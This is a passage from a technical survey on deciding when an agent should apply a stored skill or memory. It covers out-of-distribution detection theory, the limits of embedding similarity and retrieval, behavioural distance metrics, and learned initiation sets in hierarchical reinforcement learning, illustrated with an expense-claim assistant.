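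Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, no learning method can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every case, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this bound is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a detector that never raises an alarm. The limit arises because a finite sample of familiar inputs is consistent with infinitely many possible locations for the unfamiliar ones. In their proof, the right rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and no method can tell from a finite sample which number to leave out. The result also disproves a conjecture in the 2022 paper that detection would be learnable if a perfect rule existed within a sufficiently simple class.

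The answer changes if every unfamiliar input lies farther than some distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, and the learner knows $\tau$. The learner can then accept an input if it is within $\tau$ of at least one training sample and reject it otherwise. This rule is a nearest-neighbour similarity gate with threshold $\tau$. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that it never accepts an unfamiliar input, and that it wrongly rejects fewer and fewer familiar inputs as the training samples fill in the region they come from.

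If the familiar inputs fit within a region of known diameter, the learner can determine in advance how many samples are enough. Otherwise, it will still reach any desired accuracy eventually, but the number of samples it needs depends on a distribution it doesn't know. Even with a known diameter, the number of balls of radius $\tau$ needed to cover the region can grow exponentially with the dimension, which also weakens the regret bounds.

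Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar guarantees without the gap by assuming that the two kinds of input never coincide and that the density of either changes smoothly, at a rate the learner knows. Smoothness keeps unfamiliar inputs from being concentrated right next to familiar ones. Assuming that the familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) isn't sufficient in two or more dimensions. For example, if nearly all of them lie on the edge of a circle, the polygon that joins any finite number of samples misses nearly all the rest.

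How much these negative results matter in practice is open to dispute. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri likewise suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a clear gap. That is plausible for a detector that separates animal photographs from handwritten digits, but less reassuring for a gate on a skill, where dangerous inputs may differ from safe ones by a currency symbol. The learner also never sees an unfamiliar input during training, so it can't learn from the data how large the gap is, and somebody has to choose $\tau$ on other grounds.

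In these theorems, the correct label for an input depends on which distribution it came from, not on the results of using a skill. The purpose of a gate is to determine whether a skill should be used, and even a perfect detector wouldn't do that, since it would still pass the lunch bill with the forbidden bottle of wine.

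## How similarity behaves in learned representations

The guarantees for a similarity gate hold only if closeness in the embedding tracks how well an action or skill carries over. One can test this by computing the similarity between a stored item and a new task, running the task with and without the item, and checking whether higher similarity goes with a larger improvement from using the item. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this with the memories of a web-browsing agent in *What Is This Memory Useful For?* and found almost no relation. The rank correlation between cosine similarity and this improvement, called marginal utility, was 0.087, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

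### Comparing similarity with measured usefulness

Each memory in this experiment was the record of one page visit, and the median length was 7,261 tokens (words or pieces of words). The tasks were questions whose answers a program could check. A language model answered each question once with the memory in its prompt and once without it. Both prompts also contained the same four unrelated memories. A memory's marginal utility for a question was 1 if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse and 0 otherwise.

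Yang and colleagues paired 60 memories with three groups of questions, which gave 1,157 pairs:

| Question paired with the memory | Pairs | Memory helped |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer is in this memory and few others | 139 | 36.0% |
| Same type of question, but without such a match | 146 | 6.8% |
| Chosen at random | 872 | 9.4% |

Usefulness varied a lot between pairs but hardly correlated with the similarity score. The correlation was 0.164 among the pairs with a matching answer and 0.006 among the unscreened pairs.

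Yang and colleagues give two reasons to interpret these figures cautiously. First, the embedding model processed only the beginning of the memory in 96.6% of cases, so its input usually left out the answer, which tended to be near the end. In a related test, an excerpt the length of a short summary contained the answer in 0.7% of pairs when taken from the start of the memory, compared with 28.9% when taken from the end. Second, 84.8% of the utilities were exactly zero, and so many ties lower a rank correlation.

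The memory helped in 142 pairs, hurt in 34 and changed nothing in 981. With so many ties, even a score that sorted every pair perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.62. The measured correlation of 0.087 is still far below that, so ties explain only part of the result. The missing text could explain much more, and Yang and colleagues claim only that this particular embedding set-up fails to track utility.

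The same embedding model was much better at finding memories than at predicting their effect. When it ranked all 865 or 1,024 memories in a pool by similarity to the question, the top ten included on average 40% of those containing the answer, compared with about 1% by chance. The model embedded each memory in chunks of 512 tokens and ranked it by its best-matching chunk, which avoids the truncation. Embedding only the first 2,000 tokens gave 35%. Similarity search can therefore produce a decent shortlist even when its scores are a poor basis for deciding whether to use the memories it finds.

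Whether a stored item helps also depends on the agent using it, so even a perfect embedding of the text would not be enough to predict it. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model answered wrongly in 54% of the pairs where the memory contained the answer. When they repeated the experiment with a different model and the same memories and questions, the advantage of answer-bearing memories over the matched questions rose from 0.35 to 0.60. The memory had the same effect on both models (helping, hurting or doing nothing) in 225 of 275 pairs. Cosine similarity between a memory and a question is the same for both models, so it can't explain the difference.

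These were factual memories, and Yang and colleagues make no claim about skills. Their test most like a skill library used helper routines from scientific programming problems. The memories had no measurable effect in that test (122 of 127 pairs were unchanged), so it can't show whether similarity would have predicted an effect.

### When similar wording is enough

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Jetriever* that similarity search is hard to beat when the memory that matters shares words or named things with the request. They cite a comparison in which BM25, an old method that ranks texts by shared words, did better on average than every embedding-based search. Similarity search breaks down when the link between memory and request depends on knowledge that neither text contains. For example, if a user who once mentioned a nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe, they need a warning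 that macarons contain almond flour, but the request doesn't mention nuts.

Their system, Jetriever, skips the similarity search. It gives every stored exchange, together with the request, to a language-model-based scorer called Jev, which returns the probability that the exchange is needed for a good answer. Li and colleagues tested it on 125 requests of the macaron kind, each with one relevant exchange among 241:

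| Method | Relevant exchange ranked first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, user's words only | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| MiniLM embeddings, user's words only | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Jetriever | 84.8% | 94.4% |

Picking ten exchanges at random would include the right one 4.1% of the time, so the two similarity methods were not far above chance. For a request about cold medicine, the embedding method ranked the exchange in which the user reported high blood pressure 54th and BM25 ranked it 178th, while Jetriever ranked it first. With Jetriever's top five exchanges in its prompt, GPT-5-mini used the personal fact properly in 76.0% of cases. It did so in at most 16.0% of cases with earlier systems and in 84.0% when it received the fact directly.

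The choice of test partly explains the size of the gap. Li and colleagues' group built the benchmark to contain links that aren't apparent from the wording, and MiniLM is a small embedding model. On ordinary requests, Jetriever often scored the same as a system in which a language model searches the raw chat logs. In a random sample of 60 questions from a more general benchmark, the two tied on 44, and Jetriever scored higher on 13 and lower on 3. Jetriever averaged 55.4%, against 44.3% for the other system.

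Having the relevant facts also isn't enough for a model to rank well. On 20 of the requests, a general-purpose language model with 9 billion parameters placed the right exchange in its top 50 as often as Jev did (90%). But it ranked that exchange first in only 40% of cases, compared with 85% for Jev, which was trained to give probabilities that match observed frequencies. Li and colleagues conclude that the general-purpose model detected the connection but also gave high scores to many merely plausible exchanges.

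Jev's score is a judgement about usefulness, and nobody checked it against paired runs like those Yang and colleagues made. It also costs more than computing a distance. Scoring 241 exchanges cost $0.00834, so at the same price per exchange, scoring a store of 100,000 would cost about $3.50 for every request. Shortlisting by similarity would reduce the cost but discard the memories that Jetriever is meant to find.

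This suggests that a similarity gate should work best when tasks name the things that decide whether the skill applies. If every foreign receipt says "CHF" or "USD", an embedding can reflect the currency code. A train ticket marked only "Basel–Bern, 42.00" has no such code, so recognizing it as foreign requires knowing that both cities are in Switzerland.

### Cosine values that training leaves open

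The cosine similarity between two learned representations may not mean much. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, 2024) studied recommendation models that represent each user and item as a list of numbers and predict how well they match from the dot product (the sum of the products of corresponding numbers). For one common training objective, they showed that the same model can have very different cosine similarities while making exactly the same predictions.

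A user with the numbers (1, 3) and two items at (2, 1) and (2, −1) are enough to illustrate this. The predictions are 1×2 + 3×1 = 5 and 1×2 − 3×1 = −1. If the first number of each item is halved and the user's first number doubled, nothing changes in the predictions, and the same goes for dividing and multiplying by four. The similarity between the two items changes completely:

| User | Items | Predictions | Cosine between items |
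|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (2, 1), (2, −1) | 5, −1 | 0.6 |
| (2, 3) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 5, −1 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | (0.5, 1), (0.5, −1) | 5, −1 | −0.6 |

The objective measures only prediction error and the size of the combined matrix, so all these versions score equally well. In an extreme case with as many dimensions as items, Steck and colleagues found a version in which every item has zero similarity to every other item. A different objective, which penalises the user and item numbers separately, gives unique cosine values, but they note that these values are not necessarily the best measure of similarity in meaning.

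They proved this only for linear models. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties, but they didn't demonstrate this. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training for one measure and then using another. He argues that this rescaling is no longer possible if training itself keeps every embedding at length 1, as it does in many current text and image embedding models. He accepts that scaling the embeddings to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the rescaling has already distorted the angles between them.

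He overlooks a special case in his proof that the freedom disappears. Items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Stretching the first axis and shrinking the second moves them to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length 1 but a cosine of 0.5. This works only because the two items have the same squared coordinates. Items in a large, varied collection almost never all share them, so his practical advice stands.

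But even a well-defined cosine value still reflects the training objective. Normalising makes the similarities reproducible without making them relevant to the skill.

### Narrow cones and hubs

Embeddings can also crowd into a small range of directions, so that unrelated inputs have high similarity. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, almost entirely because of the 10 they share. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), Kawin Ethayarajh reported that even randomly chosen words had an average similarity close to 1 in the last layer of GPT-2, an early language model. With embeddings like these, almost every input would pass a threshold of 0.9.

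Later researchers traced much of the effect in such models to a few dimensions with very large values, and found that rescaling each dimension reduces it. Contrastive training, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart, also spreads embeddings more evenly. The problem is therefore less severe in models built for similarity search than in raw language-model layers. A designer who takes embeddings from an agent's own network to avoid adding a second model can't assume that anyone has corrected the problem.

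*Hubs* are points that are among the nearest neighbours of a very large number of other points. Miloš Radovanović and colleagues showed in *Hubs in Space* (2010) that hubs become more common as the number of effective dimensions grows. Suppose 1,000 receipts are each unusual in their own way, so that any two have a cosine of 0. A generic receipt with a little of everything in it has a cosine of about 0.03 with each of them. That similarity is very low, but it is enough to make the generic receipt the nearest neighbour of all 1,000.

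If the skill succeeded on that receipt, a gate that checks only the nearest case will find a success every time. Requiring a minimum similarity solves this example, but it may not help when the embeddings also lie in a narrow cone, because the hub's similarity can then be high in absolute terms too. Some corrections therefore lower the score of any stored item that is close to everything.

*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey of search systems, describes the reverse problem, in which a stored document can't be the nearest neighbour of any query. Suppose items are scored by dot product and three of them are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). An item at (0.2, 0.2) then scores lower than at least one of them for every nonzero query. An agent would never retrieve a skill stored at that point, however useful it was. This can't happen to distinct items if all embeddings have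 length 1, because a query identical to an item would always score highest with that item.

### Details the embedding has lost

In *feature collapse*, a network gives a new kind of input nearly the same embedding as a familiar one because it has discarded the features that distinguish them. Suppose the expense assistant's network learned to sort receipts into meals, travel and hotels. Currency doesn't help with that task, so training doesn't push the network to preserve it. The Swiss hotel bill and a domestic one can then have the same embedding, in which case no similarity threshold will separate them.

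One remedy is to train the network so that distances between embeddings stay in proportion to distances between inputs. For an encoder $f$, which turns an input into its embedding, and two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the requirement is

$$a\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \;\le\; b\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

with $a$ above zero. The left half rules out collapse, and the right half stops tiny changes from having huge effects. Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues used a training penalty with this aim in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), and later methods built similar limits into the layers of the network.

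Preserving input distance protects large differences in the input better than small ones. The letters "CHF" take up a tiny part of a scanned page, so the left half of the inequality guarantees only a tiny separation between a receipt in Swiss francs and a domestic one. A crumpled domestic receipt may differ from a flat one in far more pixels. The constraint therefore keeps the information about currency in the embedding, but doesn't ensure that currency has much effect on similarity.

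Representing a whole document or screen as one vector, a single list of numbers, causes a related loss of detail. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) calls this the single-vector bottleneck. Two items can score as highly similar because they share a general subject, even if they differ in the local detail that decides whether they match. The paper proposes keeping several vectors per input, so that a detail can have its own. The result with web-agent memories also fits this explanation, since splitting memories into chunks improved retrieval, though only from 35% to 40%.

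### How many result sets an embedding can represent

An agent with a large library often has to retrieve several skills for one task. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that the dimension of the embedding limits which sets it can return. Let there be $n$ stored items, and suppose that for every possible set of $k$ items, some query scores all of them above all the others by a gap of at least $2\gamma$. With embeddings of length 1 and dimension $d$,

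$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}.$$

The left side is the number of sets. Because of the gap, queries for different sets must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, so balls of radius $\gamma$ around the queries do not overlap. All the balls fit inside a larger ball of radius $1+\gamma$, and comparing volumes gives the bound. With 1,000 skills and a gap of 0.2, retrieving any set of 10 requires at least 23 dimensions, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that current models have.

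Weller and colleagues argue that many more dimensions are needed in practice. They optimised the vectors directly, without requiring them to represent text, and added items until the optimiser could no longer make every pair retrievable. By extending the trend, they estimated a limit of about 500,000 items for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT from sentences about what people like, with questions such as "Who likes apples?" Two of 50,000 short documents were relevant to each question. The embedding models found less than 20% of the relevant documents in their top 100 results. BM25 came close to a perfect score, mainly because the questions and relevant documents used the same words. On a smaller version with 46 documents, BM25's score fell by more than 89% when they replaced the words in the documents with synonyms.

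But the dimension bound doesn't explain these failures. The optimiser could fit the 46-document version into 12 dimensions, while trained models with far more dimensions couldn't solve it. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them at once with all 46 documents, so the questions themselves were easy.

In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) asked why roughly 1,000 dimensions are enough for huge collections. They proved that if each query has at most $k$ relevant items among $n$, a dimension of the order of $k\log n$ is enough to achieve the widest gap that can be guaranteed for $k$ relevant items. For 10 relevant items, going from a thousand stored items to a million only doubles the number of dimensions needed.

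Their work also implies that if every set of $k$ items must be retrievable, the gap $\gamma$ can be at most about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$ in any number of dimensions. For sets of 100, that is 0.05. The earlier figures from Weller and colleagues for such sets assume $\gamma = 0.1$, which no embedding can achieve. Their lower bounds are correct, but adding dimensions wouldn't make that gap possible for large sets.

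Even when good vectors exist, they may be hard to learn. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (2026) proves that for some retrieval problems, methods that learn from averages over the data, a broad class, can't efficiently find an encoder much better than a useless one. This fits a result from Weller and colleagues. When they trained a model on examples like those in LIMIT, the share of relevant documents that appeared in its top ten rose from near zero to at most 2.8%.

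Using several vectors per item helps with both problems. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of queries and documents for which single vectors must be exponentially large to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one, while a set of vectors of moderate total size is enough. On the paper's benchmark, which is built from this idea, further training improved single-vector models only slightly and multi-vector models a lot.

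These results apply to searching a library for the right combination of skills. A gate on one skill only has to output yes or no, and if it stores many past successes, the region it accepts can take almost any shape. For such a gate, the embedding's dimension matters much less than whether the embedding preserved the currency.

### Using distance to detect unfamiliar inputs

Many methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data are effectively similarity gates. The *k-nearest-neighbour score* is the distance from the new input's embedding to the $k$-th closest training embedding. The agent treats the input as unfamiliar if the score exceeds a threshold. Designers often choose the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, which gives a false refusal rate of 5% if the skill works on all of them.

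The *Mahalanobis score* measures distance from the centre of the training data and takes account of how far the data spread in each direction. For an embedding $z$, a group of training inputs with centre $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes the spread, it is

$$M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}.$$

If familiar receipts typically vary by 10 along one axis and by 1 along another, an input 5 away from the centre scores 0.5 if it lies along the first axis and 5 if it lies along the second. Its ordinary distance would be 5 in both cases. When there are several groups, such as meals and hotels, the detector uses the nearest centre.

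Yiyou Sun and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022). At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the nearest-neighbour score accepted a share of unfamiliar images about 25 percentage points lower than a strong Mahalanobis method did. That ranking has not held in general. Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein showed in *Mahalanobis++* (2025) that the Mahalanobis score's performance varied so much between models partly because embedding lengths varied. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 improved the score consistently across 44 models and made it better than other recent detectors.

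Distance can separate one set of photographs from another quite well, though the result depends a lot on the choice of model and scaling. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues object to the whole approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that tell cats from dogs. An aeroplane may happen to have such features and land among the cats, although it looks nothing like a cat, and an unusual cat may land far from the rest. Detectors that use these features measure whether an input is far away in the feature space, not whether it came from another distribution. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and combinations of several scores didn't remove the mismatch.

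Like the theorems on detection, the benchmarks score detectors on identifying where an input came from, so a detector could score perfectly and still refuse a Swiss receipt that the skill can handle because, say, the form converts currencies. The results give little idea of how many false refusals a detector would cause in an agent. They are more useful for judging whether it notices a change at all, which is valuable when an unfamiliar situation could be very harmful.

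### Training distances to follow behaviour

One can also train a network so that distance reflects what happens when an agent acts, rather than borrow a distance from another task. The usual starting point is bisimulation metrics, which bound differences in value. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2021), Amy Zhang and colleagues trained image encoders so that distances between embeddings matched an estimate of such a metric. They wanted the embedding to leave out details that don't affect rewards, such as the clouds in a driving scene.

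MICo, which Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a version that is easier to estimate from experience. For an agent following a policy $\pi$, the distance between states $x$ and $y$ satisfies

$$U(x,y) = |r_x - r_y| + \gamma\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[U(x',y')\bigr],$$

where $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the expected rewards, $x'$ and $y'$ are next states drawn independently from the two starting points, and $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward. Drawing the next states independently avoids the costly search for the best way to match two distributions. It also means that a state can have a positive distance from itself. If a state leads with equal chances to a reward of 0 or 1 and the task then ends, two independent draws differ half the time, so the state is $0.5\gamma$ away from itself. The distance still bounds how much the values of two states can differ under that policy.

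All distances of this kind depend on the variety of rewards in the data. If every recorded run ends with the same reward, setting every distance to zero satisfies the formula. A network trained on a log that contains only a skill's successes would therefore learn to treat all states as alike.

The *policy similarity metric* replaces the difference in rewards with a difference in actions. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed it in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Two states are close if the best policy acts alike in both now and is likely to keep acting alike afterwards:

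$$d(x,y) = \mathrm{D}\bigl(\pi^*(x),\pi^*(y)\bigr) + \gamma\,W_d\bigl(P^*(x),P^*(y)\bigr).$$

$\mathrm{D}$ compares the actions of the best policy $\pi^*$, $P^*(x)$ is the distribution of next states under that policy, and $W_d$ is the distance between distributions that bisimulation metrics also use. Suppose the assistant's reward is the amount it claims correctly. A reward-based metric places a 12-euro train ticket and a 300-euro hotel bill far apart, but this metric places them at distance zero if the assistant fills in the form the same way for both.

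Whether two states call for the same actions is close to the right question for a skill gate, but it is harder to answer. Somebody has to supply the best actions for the training states, and the network must then recognise, from the input alone, that a new state calls for the same actions. If no training receipt was in a foreign currency, the network may never have learned to read the currency symbol, in which case feature collapse recurs and the network gives a foreign receipt nearly the same representation as a domestic one.

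It is also hard to tell how well the trained distances work. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025), Ziyan Luo and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations mostly reported the agent's final reward. This leaves open whether the distances were accurate and whether they caused the improvement, since a method may add several components at once and an agent can benefit from any of them. Luo and colleagues compared five methods on 20 tasks with numerical inputs and 14 with images, covering 370 combinations of task and noise. They also measured how well each encoder ignored distractions, and ran tests in which only the distance objective shaped the encoder. A designer who wants to use such a distance as a gate needs direct evidence that the distance is accurate, because the gate uses the distance itself and would not benefit from a better policy.

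### Three failures and their remedies

A case can be close to past successes and still need a different action, as with the Swiss hotel bill. A stricter threshold may not prevent this kind of false acceptance. If the bill has a similarity of 0.97 to its nearest past success and an ordinary lunch has 0.93, any threshold that blocks the bill also blocks the lunch. Collecting more successes makes the problem slightly worse, because each one expands the region of the embedding space that the gate accepts. Fixing the problem requires changing what the gate measures, either by training on failures so that currency affects the decision or by adding a written condition that checks the currency.

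*Some inputs are far from past successes but need the same action.* A taxi receipt photographed at night looks nothing like a typed invoice, but copying the total works for both. The gate blocks the skill, so the assistant spends five minutes on a one-minute job. Recording more successes does help here, provided the agent sometimes runs the skill on inputs it would otherwise reject. Lowering the threshold also helps, but may let in other inputs on which the skill fails. In Jetriever's medicine example, too, the memory of high blood pressure was far from the request but essential to the answer, and Li and colleagues found it by using knowledge that was in neither text.

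A distance threshold set for one kind of receipt may not work for another. Even if distance orders the cases correctly within each kind, the same distance can mean different things for different kinds. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) gives an example from word embeddings. Among 2,710 pairs of uses in which a word had the same meaning, each doubling of the word's frequency went with a drop of about 0.01 in cosine similarity. A word 1,000 times as common as another would score about 0.1 lower for the same agreement in meaning. Frequency and the other factors in the analysis accounted for only 24% of the variation.

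Suppose the domestic lunch receipts that the expense assistant's skill handles correctly have similarities of about 0.97 to one another, while the long conference invoices it handles correctly have similarities of about 0.82. A threshold of 0.9 refuses all the invoices, but may accept a very unusual lunch receipt with a similarity of 0.91. The designer could set a separate threshold for each kind of receipt, or compare the new input's distance from its neighbours with the usual distance among those neighbours. Both methods need enough recorded outcomes for every kind of receipt, and the rare kinds, where a gate is most useful, have the fewest. Systems that reuse stored answers have the same problem when they apply one similarity threshold to every question.

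## Reinforcement-learning experiments on where a skill succeeds

An agent can also learn where a skill works by running it and recording the outcome. Most research on this uses a definition of a skill by Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, who introduced the *option* in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (1999). An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states from which the agent may start the skill
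- a policy, which chooses the actions while the skill runs
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability that the skill ends when the agent reaches a given state

In the usual scheme, the agent picks an option whose initiation set contains the current state, follows that option's policy until the stopping rule applies, and then picks again. The definition of the skill therefore already limits where it can start. For the expense assistant, the initiation set might contain every state with a home-currency receipt on the screen. The policy would fill in the form, and the skill would stop once the claim is submitted.

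### Learning the set from outcomes

In 2009, George Konidaris and Andrew Barto proposed *skill chaining*, in which an agent builds skills backwards from its goal. Bagaria and Konidaris (2020), in *Option Discovery Using Deep Skill Chaining*, extended the method to neural networks. Their agent learns each initiation set as follows:

1. It acts one step at a time until it has reached the goal a set number of times.
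2. It takes the last stretch of states from each successful run and fits a one-class classifier, which draws a boundary around these states without needing any failures.
3. It runs the new skill and labels states as positive if the skill succeeded from there and negative if it ran out of time. It then trains an ordinary two-class classifier on these labels.
4. After a fixed number of episodes, it freezes the classifier. The initiation set becomes the goal of the next skill, and the agent repeats the process until some initiation set contains its starting state.

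The classifier in step 2 is effectively a similarity gate, since it accepts states that resemble past successes. Step 3 turns it into a success predictor. One task shows why failures can be important. The agent has to fetch a key and take it to a lock, and its state includes a marker for whether it has the key. Two states at the same spot may differ only in this marker. They are almost identical by most distance measures, but a classifier trained on failures without the key can learn to separate them.

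Bagaria and Konidaris tested the method on five simulated control tasks, and it outperformed an agent without skills and two other methods for learning skills. These comparisons don't show how much the classifier contributed, because the methods differ in many other ways. But errors in an initiation set are particularly harmful in a chain, because if the set includes states from which the skill fails, the skill before it will learn to bring the agent to those states.

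### Why many skills may start anywhere

Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues note in *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, that many later methods dropped the initiation set. This makes it easier for an agent to discover its own skills, because it has to find only a policy and a stopping rule for each one. Initiation sets are also hard to learn by gradient descent, which improves a system through many small adjustments. A state is either in a set or not, so a small adjustment often leaves the set unchanged. Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues explain in *Options of Interest* (2020) that a well-known method called Option-Critic left initiation sets out because of this difficulty.

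Wan and Sutton (2022), in *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning*, question the usual reason for having initiation sets at all. The usual reason is that a skill can't be carried out in some states, but they point out that this doesn't explain why such a skill would be better than one that can start anywhere. They find a computational argument more convincing. An agent that plans by repeatedly updating the value of every state has to consider every available skill in every state, and every state in which that skill might end. The work per round is therefore

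$$\sum_{s} |\Omega(s)| \times |S|,$$

where $|\Omega(s)|$ is the number of skills and single actions available in state $s$ and $|S|$ is the number of states. With 100 states, 4 basic actions and 8 skills that can start anywhere, a round takes 100 × 12 × 100 = 120,000 operations. If only 2 of the 8 skills are available in each state, it takes 60,000.

Wan and Sutton trained an agent to maximize its reward minus a small penalty for every skill it considered. In a grid world with four rooms and eight learned skills, this training greatly reduced the planning work compared with letting skills start anywhere. The reduction was smaller with only two skills, since both seemed useful in many states. The method stores a separate entry for each state, so it would need changes to work with images or receipts.

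Wan and Sutton give the example of an agent that has just eaten and doesn't need to consider how to find food. The food-finding skill might well succeed, but it would add no value at that moment. A gate that predicts only whether a skill will succeed would still include it among the skills to consider.

Khetarpal and colleagues gave an agent in a simulated maze 16 skills and varied how strictly a gate restricted which ones it could choose. With fewer skills to choose from, the agent learned faster at first, but a strict gate limited how good its final behaviour could be.

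### Three ways a learned gate goes wrong

Bagaria and colleagues study agents that learn a skill and its initiation set at the same time. If the skill never changes, the agent can run it from many states and train a classifier on the outcomes. They identify three problems that arise when the skill is still improving.

As a skill improves, its early failures become outdated, but they stay in the training data as negative examples for states from which it has since learned to succeed. Throwing away old data would waste experience, and it isn't clear when data becomes too old to use.

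A classifier that labels every state in a failed run as a failure gives no credit for partial success. Suppose one run of the expense skill starts from a scanned receipt, reaches the page for choosing a category, and then fails. Another starts from an emailed receipt, reaches the same page and succeeds. The classifier counts the scanned receipt as a bad place to start. But the skill succeeded in one of the two runs that reached the category page, which suggests that its chance of success from the scanned receipt is also about one half.

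Initiation sets mostly shrink because excluded states tend to stay excluded, which is the pessimistic bias described earlier. Bagaria and colleagues illustrate this bias with an agent that can reach a reward of 1 in two ordinary steps, or in one step with a skill that needs practice before it works reliably. If the agent discounts rewards by 10% per step, the ordinary route is worth 0.9 and the practised skill would be worth 1. The agent soon finds the ordinary route. The unpractised skill does worse, so the agent stops using it and never learns that the skill would have become the better choice.

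### Keeping the gate up to date

To deal with the first two problems, Bagaria and colleagues introduce the *initiation value function*, $V(s)$, which estimates the probability that the current version of the skill will succeed from state $s$. A neural network learns this function by *temporal-difference learning*, which after each step moves the estimate for a state towards the estimate for the next state. A state where the skill succeeds counts as 1. In the receipt example, the category page gets a value of about 0.5, which then spreads back to the scanned receipt even though no run from there has succeeded. The estimates improve as the skill improves.

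The agent can use $V$ directly as a gate, with a threshold such as 0.5. Alternatively, it can keep the classifier and use $V$ to decide how much each old outcome should count. Each outcome gets the weight

$$w = Y\,V + (1-Y)(1-V),$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Take a state with three old failures and one recent success. An unweighted classifier would put the chance of success at about 25%. If $V$ is now 0.8, the success has a weight of 0.8 and each failure has a weight of 0.2. The weighted share of successes is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.5. If $V$ were still 0.1, the share would be under 4%.

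The weighting exaggerates the classifier's estimates, which matters if a designer wants to use them to weigh the skill against a fallback. Suppose the skill succeeds 70% of the time from some state and $V$ is correct. Successes then contribute 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and failures 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the classifier learns a success rate of 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. This does no harm with a threshold of 0.5, because the weighting raises rates above 50%, lowers rates below 50%, and leaves 50% unchanged. But the expense skill breaks even at a success rate of 80%, so a gate that treated the classifier's output as a probability would accept the skill here even though the fallback is better. Using $V$ directly avoids the distortion.

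Bagaria and colleagues also describe a variant in which every success keeps a weight of 1, reasoning that a skill that has worked once from a state will probably work again after more training. This makes the gate more lenient. By the same arithmetic, a threshold of 0.5 then admits states with a true success rate as low as about 38%.

Neither version solves the third problem, because the agent still gathers no data from states it refuses. The remedy is an exploration bonus $B(s)$, which widens the initiation set to

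$$I = \{\,s : V(s) + B(s) > T\,\}.$$

One form of the bonus is $c/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has run the skill from that state. With $V = 0.3$, $T = 0.5$ and $c = 0.5$, the score is 0.8 after one run, 0.55 after four and 0.49 after seven. The last score is below $T$, so the agent stops running the skill from that state unless $V$ has risen. $N$ then no longer changes, so the bonus stays fixed and the agent runs the skill there again only if $V$ rises. The other form is the size of the recent change in $V$, which is larger in states where the skill is getting better or worse.

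### What the experiments found

Bagaria and colleagues tested these ideas in four kinds of simulated task:

| Task | Skills | Possible starting states | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, a grid of four rooms | Reach the centre of a given room (4 skills) | Every empty cell | 5 |
| First screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game | Reach a door or a bottom corner, or get the key (5 skills) | 100 | 5 |
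| Robot arm | Open a door, flip a lever or move a slider (1 skill per task) | 250 arm positions | 4 |
| Maze with a four-legged robot | Built by skill chaining | Near one corner in tests | 5 |

In the first two tasks, the researchers set the simulator to each starting state, recorded whether the gate would allow the skill, and then ran the skill either way. The agent learned only from the runs its gate had allowed. Running the skill every time let the researchers find states where the gate refused the skill but it would have succeeded. They couldn't have found these states from an ordinary log, which contains no outcome for a refused skill.

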